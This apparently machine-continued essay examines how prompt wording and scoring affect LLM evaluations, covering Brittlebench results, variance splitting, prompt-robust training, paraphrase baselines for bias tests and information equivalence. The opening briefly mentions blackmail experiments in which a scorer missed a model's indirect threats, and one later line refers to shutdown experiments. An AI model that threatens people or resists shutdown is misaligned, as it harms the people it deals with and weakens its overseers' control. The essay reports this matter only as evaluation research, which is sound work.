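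Researchers who study a model's behavior usually have no known answer to give the judge. They ask it whether a reply contains a threat or recommends a clinic visit, and such questions have borderline cases. In one set of blackmail experiments, for example, a scorer missed threats that the model made indirectly.

The effect on a causal claim depends on which replies the scorer misses. If it misses 20% of threats in both arms of an experiment, the measured effect shrinks by 20%, but no effect appears where there was none. But if the treatment makes the model word its threats less directly, the scorer will miss more of them in the treated arm and record a drop in threats that didn't happen. Using the same prompt format in both arms does not prevent this error.

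### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Better scoring does not remove all of the sensitivity. At Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in four ways. In the latest version, from October 2026, these are:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
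- Additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases: new words, new sentence structure, or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer. Three experts who graded a smaller sample mostly agreed with the judge.

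The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the models lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
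| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores only slightly. GPT-5 was the exception, with a drop of 5.7 points, though the confidence interval is wide (0.7 to 12.4). Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Typos lowered scores more, by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. But the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than a careful experimenter would leave in a prompt. The last column is more relevant to someone choosing between two clean wordings.

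Some of these losses may still come from scoring. The models could reason freely, but the scorer counted only a letter inside a special answer tag. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options. This suggests that many replies had no valid letter in the tag.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded questions whose replies the scorer could not parse. In that analysis, typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered the model's score by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the main results give each test equal weight and the separate analysis appears to pool all the questions. Still, they suggest that unparseable replies account for only part of the loss.

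On HumanEval, a programming test, better scoring would not reduce this sensitivity. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the broken words into their code. The logic was often sound, but the code could not run. One reply, for example, had "numbe r" where the program needed "number".

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They recorded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, for every item under every version of the prompt, and split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

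total variance = variance of the items' average scores + average variance within an item

The first part is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second when the same item is right under some versions and wrong under others. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total.

In an invented example with four items, the model always gets two right and one wrong, and it gets the fourth right under half of the versions. Its accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Only the fourth item varies, with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance within items is 0.25 ÷ 4, or 0.063. The brittleness score is 0.063 ÷ 0.234, or 27%.

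The measured score was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because when a model gets nearly everything right, its results vary so little that a few unstable items can account for much of the variance. Suppose a model always answers 98 items out of 100 correctly and gets the other two right half the time. Its answers change on only two items, yet its brittleness score is 51%. The score therefore doesn't measure how many answers depend on the prompt. It also depends on which prompt changes the researchers included, as they acknowledge.

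The prompt's share is also an upper bound, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each item only once. When an answer changed, they could not tell whether the new prompt caused the change or the model might have answered differently on a second run of the same prompt.

They report that a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, however small, and covers only the six open-weight models, not Claude or GPT-5. For paraphrases, the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89. Swapping two neighbors among six models gives a correlation of 0.94, so a typical paraphrase changed the order somewhat more than that. Quotation marks and line breaks changed it more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

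### Right once and right every time

Results from Google also mix random variation with the effects of wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, and the three variants in each family change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%.

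The drop does not show that wording was the cause. Requiring several right answers in a row lowers any score short of 100%. If each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, all four in a set will be right only 89% of the time. A variant with different objects is also a new question rather than a rewording. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, which favors questions that models answer inconsistently.

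Gaps of this kind appear even when the prompt stays the same. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 17 engineering simulation tasks five times each. From these runs, the researchers estimated that it would solve 96.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 77.1% in all three. Measuring the effect of wording therefore also requires repeated runs with the same wording.

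### Training models to ignore wording

If rigid scoring caused all of the sensitivity, training a model to give the same answer to every phrasing would achieve little. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried this training on four Llama and Qwen models, two with about a billion parameters or fewer and two with 8 billion. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and then ran 11 tests on tasks that were not in the training data.

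Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that would improve the model's answer. Sadrieh calculated these adjustments separately for each phrasing of the same question. In the smaller Llama model, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments, as ordinary training does, canceled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

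In the two small models, this and a closely related method roughly halved the variance of an item's score across phrasings. But on one question that Sadrieh inspected, the model became consistently wrong. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, perhaps because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters in them.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested two other training methods, which penalize a model for treating equivalent prompts differently. Both usually did no better than simply training on varied templates. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

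Both works mainly scored written answers by their overlap with the answer key, a method that Hua and colleagues criticize. But most of the tests had short, fixed answers, and in the replies that Sadrieh inspected, the models kept to the expected form and switched between valid answers. Sadrieh also argues that log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity rather than create it, because the correct option may stay slightly ahead of the others while the answer that the model would actually write changes. In Sadrieh's results, switching to log-likelihood scoring narrowed the gap between templates. Log-likelihood scoring can evidently overstate or understate sensitivity, depending on the template and the model.

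### Steady averages and unsteady answers

When the scoring is sound, the two sides' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Ordinary rewording usually moves average accuracy by no more than a few points. With Hua and colleagues' judge, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was two points or less. In Romanou and colleagues' tests without solved examples, no model except GPT-5 lost more than about a point from paraphrasing, and two Llama models gained roughly two to three points. With solved examples, a few models lost three or four points. Individual answers still change, as the 27% in the human check shows.

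Sadrieh compared two measures of sensitivity to prompt templates. The item-level gap is the difference between an item's best and worst scores across templates, averaged over all items. The template-level gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. If a model answers half of the items correctly with one template and only the other half correctly with a second, the item-level gap is 100 points and the template-level gap is zero. In Sadrieh's models, the template-level gap was 54% smaller than the item-level gap.

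Rewording is therefore less likely to change an average over many vignettes than a result from a single patient whose advice changed with gender. This is only indirect evidence about treatment effects, because none of these experiments included a treatment.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

On questions with right answers, stronger models are usually steadier, but not always. Averaged over the four kinds of change in *Brittlebench*, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.5 points, its 70-billion-parameter version 5.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 2.6. Yet Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points, more than the smaller Qwen3-4B (4.6), and word-level changes lowered every model's score by about 6.5 points or more. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. Sadrieh found much less item-level variance in the 8-billion-parameter models than in the small ones, although in the Qwen family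 the gap between the best and worst templates grew with size.

Random variation shrinks more clearly in stronger models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models trace system failures to their causes three times each. The weaker model solved the case in some runs but not others for 32% to 36% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger one. Among the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

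Part of this improvement comes from high accuracy, since a model that answers 98% of questions correctly has little room to vary. This limit doesn't apply to opinions and judgment calls. Kamal and colleagues found that layout changes affected answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, so a strong model's consistency on an exam is weak evidence that its advice to a patient would stay the same if the format changed.

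## The view that every edit changes more than the factor under study

The experiments by Yang and colleagues include a treatment, a gender swap, unlike the accuracy tests above. Models also react to the change of text itself, so the researchers compared each swap with a neutral rewording of the same size. When they did this for several published bias tests, they could no longer distinguish most of the effects from those of rewording.

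### Putting a factor into words

A researcher can tell a language model a patient's gender only through wording, such as "28F", "a 28-year-old woman", "she", or a woman's first name. Each wording is a version of the same treatment. If the model responds differently to "28F" than to "a 28-year-old woman", then its response to the patient being a woman depends on which version the researcher uses.

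Epidemiologists know this problem from treatments that come in several forms. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that surgeons of unequal skill perform. The effect of surgery on a given patient isn't a single number if the outcome depends on who operates. Writing k for the wording of a treatment, the assumption that would remove the problem is:

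Y(x, k) = Y(x, k′) for every item and any two wordings k and k′ of the same x

VanderWeele called this treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that it can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Two ways of writing the patient's gender might lead to the same advice about visiting a clinic but different advice about lab tests.

Using the same prompt format in both arms doesn't help here, because the letter F appears in only one. VanderWeele and Hernán accordingly give each treatment its own set of versions.

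Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term they take from a paper by Hernán and VanderWeele. Replacing F with M changes the patient's gender, but it also introduces a token with its own frequency in the training text and its own associations with nearby words. The edit and its effect on the output are well defined, but the effect of gender is undefined until someone specifies which wordings count as expressing gender.

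### Three remedies from epidemiology

Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with multiple versions of a treatment, all from VanderWeele and Hernán. A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that the remaining versions don't differ, carry it out in several ways and show that the effect stays the same, or accept that versions differ and work out when an average over them is still meaningful.

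The usual advice in medicine is to define the treatment more narrowly. "Starting breastfeeding" is too vague, according to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, because some mothers stop early, some supplement with other food, and some use a bottle. Exclusive breastfeeding for three months would have fewer versions. The equivalent in a prompt experiment is to claim only that replacing "F" with "M" in this kind of message changes the advice, which is safe but rarely what the researcher wanted to know.

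Research on body weight illustrates the second option. A trial can't assign people to lose weight, only to diets or exercise programs that might improve their health in other ways. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an argument by Yanovski and colleagues that if several programs with different mechanisms produce similar improvements, weight loss itself is more likely to be the cause. A researcher could test gender the same way, by writing it as a letter, a noun, a pronoun and a name, and checking whether the model's advice shifts equally each time.

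VanderWeele and Hernán use the surgery example to defend averages. A patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know the average result over the surgeons who might operate, and no health system can send every patient to the best one. This average depends on how many operations each surgeon performs, just as an average effect of gender depends on which wordings the researcher includes and how often each occurs.

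Some epidemiologists think the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. Exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if they produce the same weight, so on the strict view it is meaningless to say that obesity causes a certain number of deaths. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that the same rule would stop researchers from studying high blood pressure or male gender as causes, which epidemiology has a history of doing successfully. Philosophers haven't settled which interventions count as well defined, as *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains. The objection has some force for prompts, since people can talk sensibly about gender bias without first agreeing on a list of wordings. But prompt researchers have less excuse for not checking whether the wording changes the result, because they can write ten versions of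 a vignette in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a patient's body.

According to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post about a conference talk, Spiegelman considers the stable unit treatment value assumption, which includes this one, "mostly not necessary" for valid causal estimates. The post's reasons are that researchers can model how one person's treatment affects another, and that real outcomes are partly random anyway. Neither reason concerns wording, and a prompt experiment can handle both issues by running each item in a separate conversation and sampling repeatedly.

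Yang and colleagues choose a version of the averaging approach. They test whether the gender edit changes the output more than a meaning-preserving edit would, rather than estimating the effect of gender over all the ways of writing it. They state that the result applies to the particular wordings used, not to gender as such.

### How the paraphrase baseline works

The method first measures the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes. GPT-5.2 then rewords the original prompt to try to change the same share without changing the meaning. It gets feedback on its count and up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share.

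Larger rewordings change more answers, so the size of the baseline rewording matters. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they should visit a clinic. A one-letter gender swap would therefore seem to have little effect if the baseline rewrote a fifth of the vignette, while almost any full rewrite would seem to have a large effect if the baseline changed only one word.

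For each item, the researchers then measure how far the model's answer moved under the targeted edit and how far it moved under the paraphrase. They prefer to measure this with the probabilities the model gives to the options. If P(j) and Q(j) are the probabilities of option j before and after an edit, and M(j) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) log₂[P(j)/M(j)] + ½ Σ Q(j) log₂[Q(j)/M(j)]

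The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02. If it falls to 0.05 instead, the divergence is about 0.71.

Yang and colleagues test for an effect by subtracting the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's divergence for each item. They then use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain.

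A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 produces the same divergence as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, so this test can't detect which way the answers moved. For that, the researchers use a regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other) between the swapped and baseline versions of item i. The indicator dᵢ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes them male, and εᵢ is noise. The coefficient β is the average shift associated with changing the person to female. If equal numbers of items are swapped in each direction, any shift common to both kinds of swap cancels out.

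### Checks on the method

Yang and colleagues tested the method on an effect that had to exist, because a strict enough baseline would make every effect disappear. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped for 87% of vignettes in Llama-3.1-8B and 96% in the 70-billion-parameter version. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

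As a negative control, they repeated the test after making the patient one year older. In the smaller model, this edit did not differ significantly from a paraphrase on four of the five measures. The fifth, a relative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, had p = 0.046, which is unsurprising with five measures tested.

Most real biases lie between these extremes. To test how well the method detects moderate effects, the researchers simulated them by adding random shifts to the models' actual log-odds. The divergence measures detected many effects that the flip rate missed. Flip rates did worst when the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources such as lab tests, which left almost no room to see a change.

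### What happened to published results

The table lists the main experiments. Some repeat the original study's design on other models, so they test whether its conclusion holds under the new method, but not whether its numbers were right.

| Items | Factor changed | Models | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: 919 medical exam questions | Gender | Two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1% (8B), 7.4% and 6.0% (70B) |
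| MedPerturb: 100 patient vignettes | Gender, writing style | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
| Q-Pain: 50 vignettes about pain treatment | Race and gender | GPT-2 Large | 4 of 5 significant group differences had a significant paraphrase effect alongside |
| DiscrimEval: 70 decisions about people | Gender, race, age | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
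| Bias-in-Bios: 4,472 biographies | Gender | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Log-odds of "professor" about 0.5 lower for women |

The MedQA result shows most clearly why a baseline is needed. Paraphrasing flipped 14.1% of the smaller model's answers, nearly as many as the 14.9% that flipped after a gender swap. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like alarming evidence of bias, because Yang and colleagues had removed questions where gender was medically relevant. The smaller model's result doesn't extend to the larger one, which flipped fewer answers under both edits but showed a gender effect above the baseline (p = 0.038 for flips and 0.016 for the divergence). The excess in flips was 1.4 percentage points, far less than the raw rate of 7.4%.

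The original MedPerturb study found that changes to gender and style affected models more than they affected clinicians. Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding colorful language such as exclamations. They applied five measures to each of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, so the 120 results are not fully independent. All five significant results came from colorful language in the smaller Llama, on two of the three questions.

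Even that result needs some care, because colorful rewrites often changed more text than the paraphrases could match. Of the 196 MedPerturb edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase of the right size. The rest had paraphrases that were too small, which makes the effect of the edits look stronger than it is. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect, since half of the colorful edits had paraphrases that reached at least 97% of the intended size. The gender results don't have this problem, because 196 of their 200 paraphrases were within the size tolerance.

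They also tested whether sampling noise would work as a baseline. They drew ten answers to each prompt and checked whether the edited prompt's answers differed from the original's by more than repeated answers to the same prompt differed from each other. This happened in 14 of the 24 combinations, including two for gender swaps in the larger Llama. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure.

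Paraphrasing alone may not explain the other 12, because the two tests also measured answers differently. The sampling test used ten written answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test used option probabilities or a majority of three answers. The paraphrase test is also stricter, since the edit must shift the answers more than another edit does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how much of the drop comes from the baseline. Still, the result shows that repeated sampling alone can't rule out a reaction to the wording.

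The method did find a bias in Bias-in-Bios, where the models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in Qwen3-8B and 0.49 in Qwen3-32B. A shift of 0.5 cuts the odds by about 40%, enough to turn a 50% chance of "professor" into 38%. But few biographies were that close to 50%. Log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and in the larger model gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias therefore rarely affected the answer, at least when the rest of the biography made the profession obvious.

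### Equal flip rates can hide different effects

The MedQA comparison is easy to overinterpret because flip rates don't measure the direction in which answers change. Paraphrases might change answers in many directions, while gender swaps consistently push them one way.

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 vignettes each have a male and a female version. The model gives different advice to the man and the woman in 149 of them. The two rows below have the same flip rate but divide the flips differently.

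| Visit recommended only for the woman | Visit recommended only for the man | Flip rate | Average effect | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 14.9% | 5.1 points | 17.5 | 0.00003 |
| 75 | 74 | 14.9% | 0.1 points | 0.007 | 0.93 |

The test here is McNemar's, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers. It ignores the 851 vignettes where both versions got the same advice, and asks whether the remaining flips divide more unevenly than coin tosses would. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is:

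(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the upper row, this is 51² / 149, or 17.5, and a result that large would almost never occur by chance. For the lower row, it is 1² / 149. In the upper row, the model sends women to the clinic noticeably more often than men, but if paraphrasing flipped 141 answers, someone comparing flip rates would treat both rows as ordinary prompt sensitivity.

Changes in the model's recommendations have to be counted from the male to the female version of each patient, not from the original to the swapped version. Suppose half of the original patients are men and half are women, and the model recommends visits slightly more often for women. Swapping the men to women adds visits, and swapping the women to men removes them. If both are counted from original to swapped, they cancel out and the average shows no bias. The regression's +1 and −1 coding prevents this mistake.

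Like flip rates, divergence measures ignore the direction of a shift, which can greatly reduce statistical power. For example, paraphrases might shift the log-odds of 100 items at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, while a gender swap causes the same random shifts plus a constant shift of 0.3. The average shift under the gender swap is then three standard errors above zero, which is easy to detect. But the average squared shift, which the divergence roughly follows when shifts are small, rises only from 1 to 1.09, less than half a standard error with 100 items.

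This matters most for DiscrimEval, a set of decisions such as whether to approve a person's request. In the larger Llama, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. Yang and colleagues found that no contrast exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but all of their tests on this dataset ignored direction. They explain that the regression with opposite directions doesn't apply as neatly here because each contrast compares one group with a single reference profile. Still, they recorded the log-odds for the reference, the contrast and the paraphrase in every scenario, so a researcher could test whether the contrast's average shift differs from the paraphrase's. Until someone does, the "0 of 14" result is weak evidence about whether the model favors one group.

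MedQA has four answer options, so it has no single direction to test. A researcher would have to choose one in advance, such as women receiving a psychiatric diagnosis more often.

### A consistent shift can still come from the wording

Finding that the answers move one way doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an experimenter writes every patient as "28F" or "28M". The shift in a single item can then have three parts:

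shift in item i = effect of gender + effect of this wording + noise in item i

Averaging over many items removes the noise, but the other two parts remain because every item uses the same two letters. If the letter M after a number affects the model in some peculiar way (it can also mean "million"), it shifts the responses to every item in the same direction. Adding more vignettes gives a more precise estimate of the two effects combined.

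Subtracting the average shift from matched paraphrases doesn't remove this error. Each vignette gets its own paraphrase, so the paraphrases' accidental effects tend to cancel across vignettes, while the effect of the wording "F" and "M" does not.

Adding a sentence unrelated to anyone's identity can change a model's output. In the Q-Pain experiment, Yang and colleagues put the words "This patient record has been reviewed" before every vignette and measured the probability that GPT-2 Large would deny pain treatment. The average probability changed significantly in all eight groups of patients. If the added sentence had mentioned race, the same shift would have looked like racial bias.

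Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the wording. If some vignettes use letters and others use nouns, pronouns or names, the accidental influences differ and partly cancel, and researchers can check whether the shift depends on one of them. The Bias-in-Bios experiment did some of this by swapping every gendered term in biographies written by different people. Its result is therefore more convincing than one obtained by swapping a single letter, although pronouns probably account for many of the changes.

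### When the name of the group is the problem

In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a consistent distortion of this kind. They used templates with a blank for a race, such as "Everything I know about ___ culture I've learned from my mother", and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Filling the blank with a different group shouldn't change the answer. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, training some on sentiment labels and only prompting others.

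For each group, the researchers counted how often a model called a positive or neutral sentence negative, and subtracted the average over all groups. They did the same for sentences a model wrongly called positive. With the main set of templates, most models wrongly called sentences about White people negative more often than average, and all the trained models wrongly called them positive less often than average. In several models, the results for White and African American people looked alike. Taken literally, these results would mean the models were prejudiced against White people.

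Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the word "White" itself affects the model's output. English-language writers often mention race when a person isn't White and omit it when the person is, so "White president" sounds odder than "Black president". Linguists call the category that usually goes unmentioned "unmarked". A sentence that states it differs from most of the model's training text, which may lead to errors. The templates showed a similar pattern for "heterosexual" and a somewhat weaker one for male gender.

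These parallels support the explanation but don't prove it. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that a proper test would require training a model on text that mentions every group's race equally often, which would be very expensive. Alternatively, texts that do mention White people's race may often be about racial conflict. The model would then have a real negative association with the word "White", but we could infer little from it about how the model treats White people whose race isn't mentioned.

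The dataset sizes point to another weakness. All three datasets have twice as many sentences about African Americans as about White people, and three times as many about American Indians as about White people. This suggests that the templates had two or three terms for those groups but only one for White people. If so, any peculiarity of that one term would have directly affected the estimate for White people as a group.

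A paraphrase baseline would not reveal the distortion, because every group's name goes into the same gap. The edits are already about the same size, and the difference between them remains. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" to isolate the effect of naming the race. They concede that, to the model, a CEO of unstated race is some mixture of groups rather than simply a White CEO.

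They also suggest using texts whose writers have stated their race elsewhere, so that the text needn't mention it. This avoids the odd phrase, but texts by different people also vary in subject, style and much else, which the researcher would have to adjust for. The problem may be shrinking in newer models. Averaged over the datasets, the largest difference between two groups in wrongly negative answers was 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B.

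### What a failure to beat the baseline means

Yang and colleagues ask readers to treat a null result as a failure to distinguish an edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the factor has no effect. Their medical experiments, apart from MedQA, used only 50 or 100 vignettes, and after correction for multiple tests, a result needed a p-value below about 0.004 to be significant. DiscrimEval had 70 scenarios and a similar threshold. Before correction, seven of its 14 contrasts had at least one measure with p below 0.05 in the larger Llama. This is weaker evidence of an effect than it may seem, because each contrast had five measures and the contrasts shared a reference profile. But it is a reason to repeat the test with more scenarios before concluding that race and age have no effect on the model's responses.

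The comparison also assumes, as the researchers did in their simulation, that a gender swap and a paraphrase of equal length cause the same amount of accidental change. Nobody has shown this. Changing "F" to "M" might disturb a model less than changing "somewhat" to "fairly". A real effect of gender could then raise the total change only to the level of the paraphrase, and the test would miss it. The gender swap could also cause more accidental change than the paraphrase, because it may alter what the model infers about the patient's circumstances, which no change of adverb would do.

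Paraphrases can also change the meaning of a message, which makes the baseline too high. One of the longer examples that Yang and colleagues print rewords a message from a patient whose arms ache after sneezing. In the original, the patient asks only whether to worry, but in the paraphrase the patient asks whether to "consider this urgent" and adds that the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to that message. If a model did the same, the baseline would count its response to the new meaning as sensitivity to surface wording. Yang and colleagues note that this problem makes their tests conservative. Short paraphrases are less likely to change the meaning, so the gender comparisons should be less affected than those for writing style.

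The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. Hedged and colorful vignettes had large effects in both Llama models when compared with a single irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, but most of these effects disappeared when the baseline was matched paraphrases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the amount of text changed. The effects of gender swaps exceeded neither baseline, which makes that null result somewhat more robust.

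Option probabilities mean little when the model writes a long, open-ended reply. Researchers can instead sample many replies, classify each one, and compare how often each answer occurs, which also works for closed models. But an estimate from ten replies is coarse, and when all ten agree, researchers can't tell whether the probability was 90% or 99.9%. In the sampling experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, at most 27 of the 100 vignettes produced any disagreement among the 20 answers to the original and edited prompts, so the other 73 or more contributed nothing to the test.

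## The view that rewording changes what the model is told

A prompt describes only a small part of a situation. The message about the aching arms gives the patient's age, weight and smoking history, but not her insurance or how far she lives from a clinic. A model advising her has to assume the rest, and rewording the message can change what it assumes. On this view, much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity is a reasonable response to different information. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) concludes that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers to them aren't evidence of failure. This also matters for shutdown experiments with ambiguous instructions.

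Even an edit that changed only one fact in a prompt would give the model evidence about other facts. This problem is in addition to that of compound treatments, where an edit also changes unintended features of the text.

### Information equivalence

Survey researchers face the same problem with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied experiments that change one detail of an imaginary scenario to learn how beliefs about that detail affect opinions. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead respondents to different beliefs about the treatment but the same beliefs about the background. If Z is the version that a respondent reads and B is what the respondent believes about the background, this means:

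B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent

Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups of people alike, but it can't stop them from imagining different situations.

In the main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it wasn't. But real democracies tend to be richer than other countries and more often allied with the United States, and respondents know this. Dafoe and colleagues therefore added placebo questions about things the treatment shouldn't affect, such as the country's wealth and main religion ten years earlier. In the basic version of the scenario, the word "democracy" shifted the average answer on all ten placebo topics.

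They tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think of the situation in the abstract had little effect. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the shift on those topics and closely related ones, but not on wealth or religion. Writing a chance event into the story worked best. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives, and the democracy with him, or dies, and the army takes over. Since luck decides the outcome, respondents can infer little from it about what the country was like before.

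All three versions of the scenario led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy. So when information equivalence fails, an estimate is unreliable but may still be correct.

### A simulated grocery store

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem when they used a language model as the respondent. They told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store and asked whether it would buy a product at a given price. They did this for 40 products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 50 answers for each combination. They also put the questions to about 1,000 Americans.

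People bought less as prices rose. The model bought less at both very low and high prices, so its demand curve was an upside-down U, even with the price of zero excluded. To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details missing from the prompt. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand, and more days until the product expired. These are sensible guesses about real stores, where an unusually cheap yogurt may be about to expire, but an experiment on price has to hold all of these details fixed.

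An example with invented numbers shows how much damage such guesses can do. The average answer at a given price depends on which kind of store the model assumes:

purchase rate at price x = sum over stores s of [purchase rate at price x in store s × probability of store s given price x]

| Assumed store | Purchase rate at $6 | Purchase rate at $10 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
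| Upscale | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Each equally likely at both prices | 75% | 55% | −20 points |
| Upscale with probability 20% at $6 and 80% at $10 | 66% | 64% | −2 points |

The higher price lowers purchases by 20 points in either store. In the last row, the higher price also suggests a store with customers who are keener to buy, and the effect almost disappears.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product is priced at $10" could introduce a question about what customers do where the price happens to be $10, or about what they would do if someone set it to $10. The right answers differ but the prompt is the same, so no model, however capable, can get both right. This follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous prompt, and it doesn't establish which of the two questions a model answers. The evidence for that is the details GPT-4o-mini filled in when asked,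 which don't show that the same details drove its purchases.

### Adding background or disclosing the design

The natural fix is to state the missing details. When Gui and Toubia gave each simulated customer an age, income, family and so on, the demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one. They then also fixed the price of a drink competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less, and never when it cost more. Mentioning the competing price had made them decide by comparing the two prices alone, although not all real shoppers check the competing price.

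They saw the same trade-off when they added facts about real survey respondents in stages and compared the model's predictions with those people's choices. With 14 demographic facts, predicted purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but with 25 facts it was back up to 20. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned. They added the facts in only one order, however, so it isn't clear whether the error rose because of the number of facts or the kind.

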